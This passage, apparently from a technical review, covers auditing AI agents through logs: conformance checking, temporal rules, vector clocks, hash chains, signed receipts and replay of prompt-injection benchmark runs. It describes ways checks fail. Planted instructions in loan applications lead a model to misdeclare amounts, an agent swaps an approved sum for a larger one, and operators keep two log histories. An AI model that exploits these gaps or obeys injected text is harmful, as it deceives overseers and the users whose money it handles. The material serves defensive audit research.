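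The worst case here is five deletions and five insertions, so the fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Adding a silent step to the net wouldn't change this result. Alignments have largely replaced token replay because they find an optimal match and don't insert tokens that distort the rest of the trace.

### A perfect score for a faulty purchase

The original purchase log scores exactly 1 by both methods. Its five events come in the right order, and the net contains no amounts.

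*CoCoMoT* (Felli, Gianola and colleagues, 2021) uses data Petri nets, which add variables to the net and conditions to its transitions. In the purchase example, "approve" could set a limit, "pay" could set an amount, and a condition on "pay" could require that the amount not exceed the limit. The paper's standard cost function adds 1 for each recorded value in a matched event that differs from the value in the model's run. The purchase log no longer fits, because no permitted run has a limit of 400 and a payment of 450.

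Two repairs have the minimum cost of 1. Either the payment should have been 400 or the approval should have been 450. A person would find only the first sensible, but this cost function doesn't distinguish between them. More data can break the tie. If the model also requires the approved limit to equal the quoted price, the second repair has to change the quote as well, which raises its cost to 2. The overpayment is then the only minimum-cost explanation.

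Under the same function, a payment of 45,000 euros would also receive a penalty of 1, because the function treats a value as either right or wrong. Felli and colleagues' method accepts other penalties, such as ones that grow with the size of the error. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) proposes fuzzy sets, which let a value partly satisfy a condition.

Data conditions don't help detect the missing carrier record. To detect it, the auditor has to reserve the activity "ship" for carrier records, so that every alignment has to insert that step.

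### Harmless detours and serious breaches

The main objection to fitness scores is that they don't distinguish a harmless detour from a serious breach. If every mismatch carries a penalty of 1, the detour can even score worse than the breach. The table below compares versions of the purchase only by the order of their steps. In the weighted columns, a missing approval and a payment that the model has no place for each carry a penalty of 10, while every other mismatch still carries a penalty of 1.

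| What happened | Unit cost | Fitness | Weighted cost | Weighted fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller sends two extra quotes while haggling | 2 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Buyer agent pays, then gets approval | 2 | 0.80 | 11 | 0.61 |
| Buyer agent never gets approval | 1 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Buyer agent pays before approval and again after it | 1 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.74 |

If every deviation counts as 1, the agent that never asked permission scores better than the one whose supplier haggled. The agent that paid twice scores best, because deleting its first payment leaves a trace that fits the model perfectly.

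The usual reply is that penalties for deviations don't have to be equal. Rafiei and colleagues note that skipping a payment may be more serious than sending too many letters. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention functions that mark some activities as milestones and impose an excessive penalty for omitting them. With the weights in the table, haggling scores far above all three breaches.

The weights need care, though, because the software picks the alignment with the lowest total weight. If a missing approval were the only deviation with a weight of 10, the early payment would still have a total of just 2, because the best alignment would leave the approval in place and move the payment, adding 1 for deleting it and 1 for inserting it later. The reversal gets a high total only if moving the approval and moving the payment both have high weights. Even then, the double payment scores better than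 the single early one, partly because a longer trace has a higher worst-case total.

Most alignment methods use the standard costs in practice, according to *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets*. The paper also describes an approach that derives costs from historical logs to find the most probable explanation of a deviation. That may be sensible for diagnosing a clerical error, but a deviation's frequency is a poor measure of its harm. For example, if an agent routinely pays first, costs derived from its logs would make paying first look normal.

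So the reply works, but only once someone has decided which deviations are serious. The auditor could then also write "no payment without an earlier approval" as a rule and report each breach of it. A fitness score is still useful for sorting thousands of runs or noticing that an agent's behaviour has changed after an update, but the moves in the alignment are much more informative for judging a single purchase.

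### Declare: a list of rules instead of a map

The haggling seller lost points only because the net allowed a single quote. A designer could add a loop for further quotes, but a language-model agent may also check stock, ask a question or compare suppliers, and a net that allowed every such action would become unwieldy.

By contrast, Declare, a language introduced by Pesic and van der Aalst, lists constraints a trace must satisfy without laying out the flow of activities (*Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, 2015). Anything the constraints don't forbid is allowed. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) calls this an "open" style because agents can choose how to do their tasks as long as the resulting trace complies. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) says the declarative approach was meant for loosely structured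 processes with high variability, a description that fits most agent work.

Each constraint fills in a template, and each template has a formula in temporal logic. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) lists the main ones, three of which suit the purchase:

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence(approve, pay) | ¬pay W approve | No payment happens until there has been an approval |
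| Response(pay, ship) | G(pay → F ship) | After every payment, a shipment follows at some point |
| Alternate precedence(approve, pay) | Precedence(approve, pay) ∧ G(pay → X<sub>w</sub> Precedence(approve, pay)) | Every payment needs a new approval |

In the formulas, G means "always", F means "at some later time", and W means that the first condition holds until the second comes true, if it ever does. X<sub>w</sub> means "from the next event on, if there is one".

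Two extra quotes break none of these rules, but a payment before approval violates precedence at the payment event. An agent that gets one approval and then pays twice satisfies plain precedence but violates the alternate version. This distinction is useful when software retries failed calls. The plain templates ignore amounts, so the 450 euros would pass here too unless the auditor uses a version of Declare with conditions on data.

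Declare can express whatever a net can, at least if the net is well-behaved. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) gives an algorithm that turns such a net into a list of constraints. A trace satisfies the whole list exactly when it is a run of the net.

An open model allows anything its rules don't forbid, so it misses violations of any rule its author forgot. If the buyer agent sent the user's card number to a stranger, the strict purchase net would flag an unexpected event, provided that the log had a label for it, but the three constraints above would not. An auditor therefore has to choose between a model that produces many false alarms and a list of constraints that catches only violations of the rules its author thought to include. For agents with many valid routes, the list is usually the better start, with a separate search for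 activities that appear in no rule.

### What an alignment costs to compute

To find the best alignment, software turns the trace into a small Petri net and joins it to the model so that matching steps can fire together. It then searches the joint net for the path from start to finish with the lowest total penalty for mismatches. The number of possible states can grow extremely large, which makes this search difficult.

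Schwanen and van der Aalst worked out how hard it is, for different kinds of process model, to decide whether a trace has an alignment whose total penalty for deviations is within a given limit.

| Kind of model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nets with at most one token per place, even if every run can finish properly | PSPACE-complete |
| Process trees, which nest sequences, choices, loops and parallel blocks | NP-complete |
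| Process trees without parallel blocks, or with each activity name used only once | Polynomial time |
| Nets in which the total number of tokens stays below a fixed constant | Polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. Felli and colleagues place their data-aware version in NP, but their encoding depends on the length of a run of the model. Plain nets are a special case of this version, so the newer result suggests that the NP bound holds only where short runs exist.

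The purchase net has one token, so it falls in the easy group. Parallel work makes alignments hard to compute. For example, three agents might each follow a fixed script and write to one log without recording their names. To decide whether the log is a legal mixture of the scripts, a program has to work out which agent made which entry, and with enough agents there are too many possible assignments to try. Designers of agent logs can easily remove this ambiguity by recording the agent's name with each event.

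These are worst cases, and short traces are often quick to align. An auditor with a large log can also run token replay first, since it is much faster, and align only the traces that fail replay.

### Events that belong to several cases

An ordinary event log assigns each event to one case. Suppose the buyer agent settles two 400-euro orders with a single 800-euro transfer. If the analyst copies the transfer into both orders' traces, each order appears overpaid by 400 euros. If the analyst puts it in only one trace, the other order appears unpaid.

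Object-centric logs avoid this by linking an event to every object it concerns, such as two orders and an invoice. In *Object-Centric Alignments*, Liss, Adams and van der Aalst (2023) tested the difference on records of loan applications, where an application can have several offers. They altered one case so that the application showed an accepted offer while the offer showed a cancellation. Aligning the application and the offer separately gave contradictory results. In the application's alignment, the acceptance was valid and the follow-up steps were missing, while the offer's alignment showed no problem with the order of its events. The object-centric alignment covered both objects and marked the acceptance as the step that didn't belong.

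This accuracy takes computing time. Liss and colleagues aligned 755 variants with 3 to 20 events and 2 to 7 objects each. The fastest alignment took 0.007 seconds and the slowest almost 18 minutes. The time grew exponentially with the number of events, the number of objects and the alignment cost. Their method also assumes that the log names every object, so it can't show that an invoice is missing altogether.

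Later work makes the links between objects more precise. In *Object-Centric Conformance Alignments with Synchronization (Extended Version)*, Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2023) track object identity, which matters if a seller ships the right number of parcels to the wrong buyers. *Process Mining in 2025*, an overview by van der Aalst's research group, describes OC-DECLARE, a form of Declare with rules about how an order and all its items should interact.

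An alignment shows where a log and a model disagree, but either one may be wrong. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen, 2025) gives the example of a deliverer who rings at one customer's door without the ring being logged. The deliverer then rings at the door of another customer, who had asked to collect at a depot. The log is incomplete in the first case, while the deliverer departed from the process in the second. The paper's relaxed alignments let an event match the model for some of the objects involved and not for others, which helps to locate the part that can't be trusted.

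### When several organisations hold the log

Agents from different firms leave their records in different places, and the firms may not want to share them with each other. In the simplest case, one party has the log and the other has the model. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos et al., 2026) describes how to run token replay on encrypted data in this case. The log's owner encrypts the current token positions and the next event, and the model's owner computes the new positions without decrypting anything. Six traces of 5 to 13 events took between 19 and 37 seconds each, compared with milliseconds without encryption. But the log's owner can read the token positions that come back, so it may learn something about the model.

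More often, each firm has only part of the log. In Rafiei and colleagues' method, each organisation checks its full private log against its own private model. The organisations then share only the events that send or receive something, and check this combined log against a joint model of the communication. They look for messages that nobody received, receipts of messages that nobody sent, and receipts dated before the message was sent. A case's total cost is the sum of the local costs and the communication errors that the combined log confirms. This sum can count a fault twice. In their worked example, a payment that the supplier never recorded as collected adds 1 to the supplier's local cost and 1 to the manufacturer's communication cost.

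The method was tested on a simulated supply chain with a manufacturer, a supplier and a shipper, which together produced 6,660 events in 297 cases. Three kinds of fault were introduced: the manufacturer's record of a dispatch was removed in 10 cases, the shipper's record of preparing a shipment was removed in 19, and a delivery was shifted in 5 so that the manufacturer appeared to receive the goods before the shipper delivered them. The supplier's log looked perfect, although the supplier was a party to the first two kinds of fault. The manufacturer and the shipper each noticed a gap in their own records but couldn't tell from those records alone that a miscommunication had caused it. The reversed order of delivery and receipt appeared only in the combined log.

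The 19 altered shipments closely resemble the unsupported "shipped" entry in the purchase log. The seller's log fits the seller's model, and a carrier that never received the order has no trace of it to check. The mismatch appears only when someone joins the two logs by order number.

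## Theory: what incomplete, disordered or altered logs can settle

The methods described so far work best on logs that record every event accurately and in the right order. Real logs often don't. An export may stop before the parcel leaves the warehouse, two firms' clocks may be out of sync, and whoever keeps a log can usually edit it. An auditor can still draw some conclusions from a defective log, but which ones depends on the rule and the defect.

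### Verdicts on a log that may still grow

Nothing that happens after day 1 can make the payment of 450 euros comply with an approval of 400. But "the seller must eventually ship" has no deadline, so a log that may still grow can't show that the seller broke it. Computer scientists call a rule that forbids something a safety property, and a rule that requires something to happen eventually a liveness property.

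A checker therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided", for logs that neither prove a breach nor rule one out. The table shows what a log can establish about four rules when more events may still follow. It assumes that only a carrier record counts as shipping.

| Rule | Can the log show that it was kept? | Can the log show that it was broken? | Purchase log on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment exceeds the approved amount | No, a later payment may exceed it | Yes | Broken on day 1 |
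| The seller ships at some point | Yes | No | Undecided |
| The seller ships within 3 days of the payment in event 4 | Yes | Yes, once the deadline passes | Broken at the end of day 4, if no record is missing |
| Every payment is followed by a shipment at some point | No | No | Undecided |

The last rule stays undecided however long the log grows. Even if every payment so far has a shipment, a later one may not, and a missing shipment may still come. This rule is the Response constraint from the Declare example, where it gets a definite verdict only because process mining treats each trace as finished.

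Rule writers can avoid this problem by adding a deadline or defining when a case ends. An A2A task's final state could mark that point, provided the parties agree that no obligation continues after the task ends. The end of an exported log is a poor marker, because it may only mark when someone stopped copying the log.

A deadline makes a breach provable, but proving that a deadline was missed takes more evidence than proving a forbidden act. The overpayment is an event in the log, whereas a missed deadline is the absence of one, so the auditor has to know that any record the carrier made would already be in the log. If the carrier uploads its records once a week, the record of a parcel that left on day 3 may still be missing on day 6, and a verdict of "broken" would be premature. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu,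 2017) presents a way to check rules about timing and data values when messages to the monitor arrive late or never.

Waiting for more log entries doesn't settle every open question. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) treats an audit log as assigning "true", "false" or "unknown" to each basic statement. Statements about the future, such as whether the parcel will leave, are unknown, though later entries may settle them. "Subjective" statements, such as whether the buyer agent overpaid in good faith, are also unknown, and system logs don't settle them.

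### What an agent could have known

When several agents act at once, the order of events in a combined log can be misleading. Causal order is safer because it relies only on the sequence of each agent's own events and on each message being sent before it is received. If no chain of these relations connects two events, neither could have influenced the other, regardless of their timestamps.

Vector clocks record this order as the agents run. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the system. At each event it adds 1 to its own counter, and it attaches the whole list to every message it sends. When an agent receives a message, it keeps the larger of the two lists' numbers in each position, then adds 1 to its own counter. One event causally precedes another exactly when their lists differ and no counter in the first event's list exceeds the matching counter in the second's.

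*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example where this matters. A TestRunner agent tests a proposed code change, a Security agent scans it, and an Orchestrator sends a merge proposal to a Committer agent. The Committer may merge if it has seen the required tests pass and has seen no later failure. A similar condition applies to the security scan. Both results must be for the version in the proposal, not an older one.

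In the run Bollig describes, the pass reaches the Committer, a further test then fails, and the Committer merges while the failure report is still in transit. The table shows a simplified version of this run with the vector clocks filled in. It omits the Security agent and the initial assignments.

| Event, by time of occurrence | TestRunner's counter | Orchestrator's counter | Committer's counter |
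|---|---|---|---|
| TestRunner sends "passed" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Committer receives "passed" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TestRunner sends "failed" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Orchestrator sends the merge proposal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Committer receives the proposal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Committer merges | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Committer receives "failed" | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The merge's list has a 1 for the TestRunner, so the TestRunner's first event is the only one of its events that could have influenced the decision. The failure has the list (2, 0, 0) and the merge has (1, 1, 3). The first counter is higher for the failure and the other two are higher for the merge, so neither event precedes the other.

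A log sorted by sending time shows the failure before the merge. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that the Committer merged code it knew to be faulty. The causal order shows that the Committer followed its rule, given the information it had. If the merge was still a bad outcome, the auditor should ask why the report was slow, or why the designer let the Committer merge while further tests were running.

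Causal order is limited evidence of blame. It can show that information hadn't reached an agent, but a logged receipt doesn't prove that the language model took the message into account. An agent can also look blameless because it was slow to open its messages. If the software logs a receipt only when the agent opens a message, a failure report that sat unread for an hour counts as in transit for that hour.

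Bollig built this check to control live decisions, with each agent evaluating rules over the events it could know about. He proved that an agent's local verdict always matches the rule's formal meaning and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Checking the code-review rule took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. These figures cover only the monitor's own work, not encoding or transmission. Message data grows with the number of agents, rising from 1.1 kilobytes per message with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 in a test with 16 conditions.

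The rules themselves are easy to get wrong. Bollig asked a coding agent running gpt-6-astra to write workflows from short descriptions. All six final versions worked, but one draft checked a condition against the wrong agent's history, and the coding agent's own tests exposed the error.

Agents don't strictly need to record vector clocks, because a program can compute them afterwards if it has every agent's log and an identifier that links each receipt to its sending. Recorded clocks are most useful when some logs are unavailable, because the clock on each surviving message still shows how much its sender could have known.

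### Checking separate logs together

Suppose each firm hands over its own log and the firms' clocks aren't synchronised. The auditor may then be able to merge the logs into one sequence in many ways. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (Weil-Kennedy, Rammal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the protocol allows at least one of these sequences.

The check starts from an interaction model, a diagram of which messages the parties may exchange, with choices, loops and parallel parts. Software converts the model into a finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows that each stand for sending or receiving a particular message. It then starts at the top of every log and repeatedly takes the next event from one of them, choosing only events that the automaton allows in its current state. The logs pass if the software can reach the end of all of them in an accepting state.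 If it tries every possibility without success, the events have no legal order.

The number of situations to explore can grow with the product of the logs' lengths. For three logs of 80 events each and an automaton with 94 states, the upper limit is about 50 million. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues therefore also designed a procedure that first checks each log against its owner's part of the model, then searches only the parts of the automaton that are compatible with every log.

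This procedure also helps to locate the fault, because it distinguishes three kinds of error. In the first, a local error, one log is impossible on its own, and the software identifies its owner. In the second, each log is possible on its own, but no single path through the model fits them all. In the paper's example, one client's log shows that it subscribed to a topic, but the log of the broker that hosts the topic fits only a run in which nobody subscribed. In the third, such a path may exist, but the logs still can't be interleaved, for instance because one party recorded four rounds of a loop and the other recorded five. For the second and third kinds, the check shows that the logs contradict each other but not whose log is wrong.

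The extra information takes longer to compute. On mixed sets of 1,000 cases, each 200 to 250 events long, the simple search averaged between 0.08 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the automaton, and the more informative procedure between 2.7 and 8 seconds. The more informative procedure was usually faster when the fault lay in a single log, because it could stop early. It would be sensible for an auditor to run the simple search first and use the slower procedure only on the cases that fail.

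The method passes a set of logs if any possible order of their events is legal, so it can miss violations. Suppose the user's log contains only "approved 400" and the buyer agent's log contains only "paid 400". The approval could have come first, so the logs pass even if the agent paid an hour before the approval. If the agent's log also records the approval's arrival, the order of its entries shows whether the agent paid before receiving it. Reliable timestamps would also establish the order, which is one reason securities regulators set rules for firms' clocks.

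The procedure assumes that every log is complete. If the client's subscription message had been lost, the client and broker would have produced the same contradictory logs as in the example, and the check would report an error although both had behaved correctly. The procedure also checks only message types, so it would miss the 50-euro overpayment. Finally, it needs an identifier that marks which messages belong to the same session, which MCP itself no longer provides.

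### Gaps and contradictions

A verdict can depend entirely on an event that the log doesn't show. Suppose a variant of the purchase log contains a request, a quote for 400, an illegible entry and a payment of 400, in that order. After a quote, the protocol allows only an approval by the user or a revised quote by the seller. The buyer agent complied if the illegible entry was an approval, but paid without permission if it was a revised quote.

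*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes strong from conditional compliance for such cases. This trace complies conditionally because it is legal if the missing event was an approval. That result is more useful to an auditor than "undecided" because it identifies the evidence to look for. Here, the auditor would ask the user for a record of the approval.

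*Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information* represents a gap in a log as the set of all traces that could have occurred there. A verdict is certain if it is the same for every trace in the set. For instance, if the log records a payment to a supplier on a forbidden list, the verdict is a violation whatever happened in the gap.

Contradictory logs require similar reasoning. *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2012) presents a policy language with three truth values for reasoning about missing knowledge and disagreements. In three-valued logic, a statement can be true or false even if part of it is unknown. For example, "A and B" is false if B is false, even if A is unknown.

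Suppose that in the original purchase, the buyer agent's log contains an approval of 400 euros and the user's log contains none. The rule requires an approval of at least the amount paid. A payment of 450 euros breaks this rule whichever log is right, so the auditor can give a verdict without resolving the dispute. If the agent had paid 400 euros, the verdict would have to be "unknown" because it would depend on the disputed approval.

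An auditor may also want to know which explanation of a gap is most likely. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) adds probabilities to a formal description of a protocol. It refines an approach to agent protocols that dates from *Mind the Gap*. Wherever the protocol allows several events, the description gives the probability of each. At a gap, the checker follows every allowed event and multiplies the probabilities along each path.

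In one example, the first event is missing and could be either of two messages, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The next recorded event is legal only after the more likely message. The checker drops the path that starts with the less likely message but keeps the other path's probability at 0.7. Raising it to 1 would be wrong, because the less likely message might have come first, in which case the recorded event is a violation.

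In the purchase with the illegible entry, an auditor cannot conclude that the agent had approval just because it paid. Payment requires approval, but that inference assumes the agent followed the rule, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

The same log can imply very different chances of a breach, depending on how likely the agent is to pay when it lacks approval. Suppose that approvals follow quotes 70% of the time, revised quotes follow the other 30%, and the agent always pays once it has approval. If it also pays after 1% of revised quotes, the chance that this payment lacked approval is 0.003/0.703, or about 0.4%. If it pays after half of them, the chance is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%.

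Ancona and colleagues' method fills gaps only with events that the protocol allows, which excludes the possibility that a missing event was a violation. It also needs one gap for each missing event, so the auditor has to know how many events are missing. The number of possible explanations grows quickly. In their example, two consecutive gaps produce four explanations, with probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.09. A finished log makes the search somewhat easier, because the software can follow one explanation to the end before trying the next, whereas a live monitor has to track them all at once.

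They also treat disagreement between observers as a source of gaps. If three observers agree on the first and third events but not on the second and fourth, the combined trace keeps the first and third and has gaps at the other two. This method is simple, but it ignores that the observers named only a few candidates for each disputed event. It also gives a guilty party an incentive to lie. For example, a seller whose log shows that it received a cancellation could alter that entry and turn an agreed event into a gap. An auditor therefore has reason to ask who could have changed the records before treating a contradiction as honest uncertainty.

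### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable by including in each new record the hash of the record before it. A hash is a short fixed-length code that a hash function computes from any text. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash.

Suppose the purchase log is a hash chain and the buyer agent's operator later changes event 4 from 450 to 400 euros. The new hash of event 4 no longer matches the one stored in event 5, but the operator can recalculate event 5 as well so that every link fits again. The forgery fails only if someone outside the operator's control already has the original final hash. If the user received that hash on day 5, the altered chain won't match it.

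A digital signature limits who can rebuild the chain. The log's keeper signs hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify them. This stops outsiders, and agents without access to the private key, from producing a convincing replacement, but it doesn't stop the keeper.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system of this kind for agents that move money. Janus links each record to the one before it and groups records into segments. For each segment, it calculates one hash that depends on all its records, then signs the hash together with the number of records and their position in the sequence. Verifying a log of 100 million events took 254.5 seconds on a laptop. The log filled 46 gibibytes, or roughly 490 bytes per event.

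Janus also delays each step that needs a decision, mainly because it has to read the log first. The median delay was 5.4 milliseconds when the system handled one step at a time, 13.5 milliseconds when it handled eight at once on a fuller log, and 65.9 milliseconds when it handled 256 at once. For a purchase or a loan, even the longest of these delays is short compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

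Some attacks remain possible. A signed chain reveals records deleted from the middle of a log, but a log with its last records cut off looks like a shorter, valid log. Janus detects the cut only if the auditor has a signed summary of the log or a final hash from another source. As Arslan acknowledges, signatures prove who wrote a log but not that the writer kept only one. An operator could keep two consistent histories and show one to the bank and the other to the customer. Publishing the final hashes regularly would prevent this, but Janus doesn't do so.

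A chain's usefulness also depends on which fields it protects. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a system that records tool calls as well as less visible steps that move information within an agent's software, such as adding a tool result to the prompt, replacing an old conversation with a summary, or saving a fact to long-term memory. Each of these steps produces a chained record. Producing a record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the step, and records averaged 524 bytes. A run with a thousand steps would therefore add about half a megabyte, plus the full texts, which the system stores elsewhere.

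Shah and Kathrotia tested these records on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with planted faults, such as the reuse of an old approval after a rollback. Checking a log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% of the faults, while checking the full records caught 98.3%. Neither check raised a false alarm on the harmless runs. They planted the kinds of faults their records were meant to expose, so the detection rate may well be lower for other kinds. The gap still suggests that making an ordinary tool log tamper-proof would do little to reveal faults the log never captured.

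### Signed receipts on both sides

With a hash chain, one party usually keeps the record. Signed receipts spread the evidence between two parties:

1. The seller agent signs its quote and sends it.
2. The buyer agent checks the signature and returns a receipt that contains the hash of the quote and the buyer agent's own signature.
3. Each side stores the signed quote and the signed receipt.

If the seller later claims to have quoted 500 euros, the buyer can produce the seller's signature on 400. If the buyer claims that the quote never arrived, the seller can produce the receipt. Neither can change its own copy without detection, because it would no longer match the other side's. An operator that keeps two versions of a conversation also risks being caught when two of its counterparties compare receipts.

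At the end of an exchange, the recipient can read the last message and decline to send a receipt, so the sender cannot prove delivery. Asking for a receipt for the receipt only moves the problem one message further. A trusted intermediary that timestamps both messages can help, but then both sides depend on it.

Janus has a related feature, although its log still has only one writer. Each participant can sign the answers it gives, such as a validator's refusal of a loan. In a test with this feature on, the audit confirmed the signatures on all 186 answers and results. The median time per loan application was 112.4 milliseconds with signing and 113.0 without, so signing added no measurable delay. But the container that ran the agent could read the validator's key, so the signatures couldn't prove that the agent hadn't written the validator's answers itself. Arslan has since given each container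 only its own keys.

A signature also has to cover the right content. While designing his tests, Arslan found that an earlier version of Janus tied an approval to an attempt at a step but not to the proposed amount. An agent could ask for approval of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while the request was pending, and have the approval count for the larger sum. That version had passed Janus's own audit because the audit recalculated each decision separately, and each one looked correct. Janus now ties each answer to the facts of the proposal. In the purchase log, the user's receipt should therefore contain the hash of "pay 400 euros to this seller for this order", because a receipt that said only "approved" would fit any payment.

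### Auditing messages without reading them

Firms may refuse to show an auditor their agents' messages. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, apply this to MCP in four steps:

1. A trusted authority prepares public parameters for the statement that agents will have to prove.
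2. Two agents communicate over MCP as usual, and each stores the messages.
3. After the session, an agent counts its messages by type, calculates a hash of each one and generates a proof that the counts and hashes belong to the same messages.
4. The auditor receives the counts, the hashes and the proof, and checks the proof without seeing any message.

A valid proof establishes that the agent has messages with these hashes, that each has the required format and one of eight known types, and that the counts are correct. In the purchase example, an auditor could learn that a session contained one approval and one payment. The proof wouldn't cover their order or amounts, so it wouldn't reveal the overpayment. A designer could write a different statement that compares the two amounts, but would have to do so in advance, and the agent would have to do more computation.

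The larger problem is that the hashes come from the agent under audit. It could leave out an embarrassing message, or invent a whole conversation, and still produce a valid proof about the data it hashed. If the other party independently sent the auditor its own hashes, the auditor could compare the two lists. Combining the proof with signed receipts would provide these hashes.

Jing and Qi report an overhead below 4.14% of communication time for sessions of eight messages. In some places they say this figure is for generating the proof, and in another for verifying it, and they give absolute times only in charts. The agents generate proofs after the session, so the messages aren't delayed. The tested messages were at most 64 bytes long, about one short sentence. In tests with up to 512 messages, proving time grew faster than the number of messages, while verification time stayed roughly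 constant. These results don't show that the method would be practical for the long texts language-model agents typically exchange.

### Unaltered but false

None of these methods ensures that a record is true. If the seller agent writes "shipped" on day 3 without sending anything, a hash chain will preserve the false statement and a signature will prove who made it. The record is still useful because the seller can't later deny having written it. A hash chain will also preserve text that an attacker planted to mislead a checker.

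Arslan's loan experiment shows how a false value can pass every check. A language model read each application and declared the amount requested, and Janus refused amounts over 5,000 euros. Two applications contained instructions or a footnote that led the model to declare 4,000 euros, although the experiment's labels listed the requested amounts as 40,000 and 60,000. In the original run, the same model also assessed the applications in a separate step and rejected both. When Arslan replaced that step with a program that approved everything, Janus paid out 4,000 euros on each. Janus had checked the declared amounts correctly, and the signed log was intact. An auditor could have found the discrepancy only by comparing the declared amounts with the applications.

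It therefore matters who writes a record as well as who can change it, and Wang and colleagues treat these as separate attributes of a trace. Shah and Kathrotia have the software around the language model create the records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. When the model calls a payment tool, the software can record the exact amount sent to the payment service. Checking whether that amount matches what the customer wanted still requires interpreting text.

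### Acts that leave no record

Sometimes a record is missing by accident, as when an agent pays and then crashes before writing the log entry. Janus avoids this by storing the decision before releasing the payment. A crash can then leave a recorded decision without a payment, which an auditor can follow up. Arslan abruptly stopped the log-writing program 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no damage to the chain.

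This protection applies only to actions that pass through the system. In one mode, Janus sits between the agent and its tools and can withhold a call. In the mode used for the loan experiment, the agent's own software makes the payment after Janus permits it. If that software paid despite a refusal, the Janus log would contain a valid refusal, and only the payment record would show that the payment was made. Shah and Kathrotia also leave open the case in which an attacker steers an agent onto a channel that the software doesn't log.

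If records are numbered and chained, an auditor can tell that someone removed entry 57, because entry 58 refers to it, but can't tell that an event was never logged. To find an unrecorded payment, the auditor has to check the log of another participant, such as the bank, for transactions missing from the agent's log. If the agent passed the customer's address to a stranger over an unlogged channel, the stranger may have the only record.

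## Experiments: replaying recorded agent runs against rules

A temporal rule gives a definite verdict on a complete and accurate trace. An auditor also needs to know what share of bad runs the rule would catch in practice and what share of harmless ones it would flag. Researchers can measure both rates without running an agent. They take traces that other teams have recorded and labelled, replay them through a checker, and compare its verdicts with the labels.

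*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed three public collections of agent runs against five general rules about approval. The rules flagged about 70% of the attacks in two of the collections but also 29% of the harmless runs, mainly because the runs contain hardly any approvals.

### The recorded runs

Most of the runs come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. AgentDojo simulates an office suite, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals combine into 629 test cases. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to determine whether the agent finished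 the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

The public release holds about 36,700 recorded runs by various models. Kekatos and colleagues focused on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They had 6,680 usable runs with an attack and 123 without. The attack succeeded in 1,931 runs.

STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually, followed by a harmful final step. It has no harmless runs, so we can use it to measure a detection rate but not a benign firing rate. R-Judge has 571 records of agents at work, 301 unsafe and 270 safe, in settings that include smart homes and traffic control.

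### Five rules and a list of keywords

Each of the five rules requires approval before a certain kind of risky action. The table shows how often each rule flagged a GPT-4o run in AgentDojo. One run can break several rules, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Risky action | Typical words in the tool's name | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or cancelling | delete, cancel, purge | 15.9% | 4.1% |
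| Removing a protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Committing money | transfer, payment, buy | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | send_email, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Changing a device or setting | set_, execute, update_ | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

A script assigns each event a type by looking for keywords in the tool's name. It finds approvals the same way, using words like "confirm" and "consent". For the general rules, it keeps only each action's category and the run the action belongs to.

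For STAC, the typed events then went to MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that a rule can refer to particular values, such as one payee or one file, and "metric" means that it can set time limits. MonPoly searches for violations, so a rule that data may leave only within 24 hours of consent takes this form:

export(o) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] consent(o))

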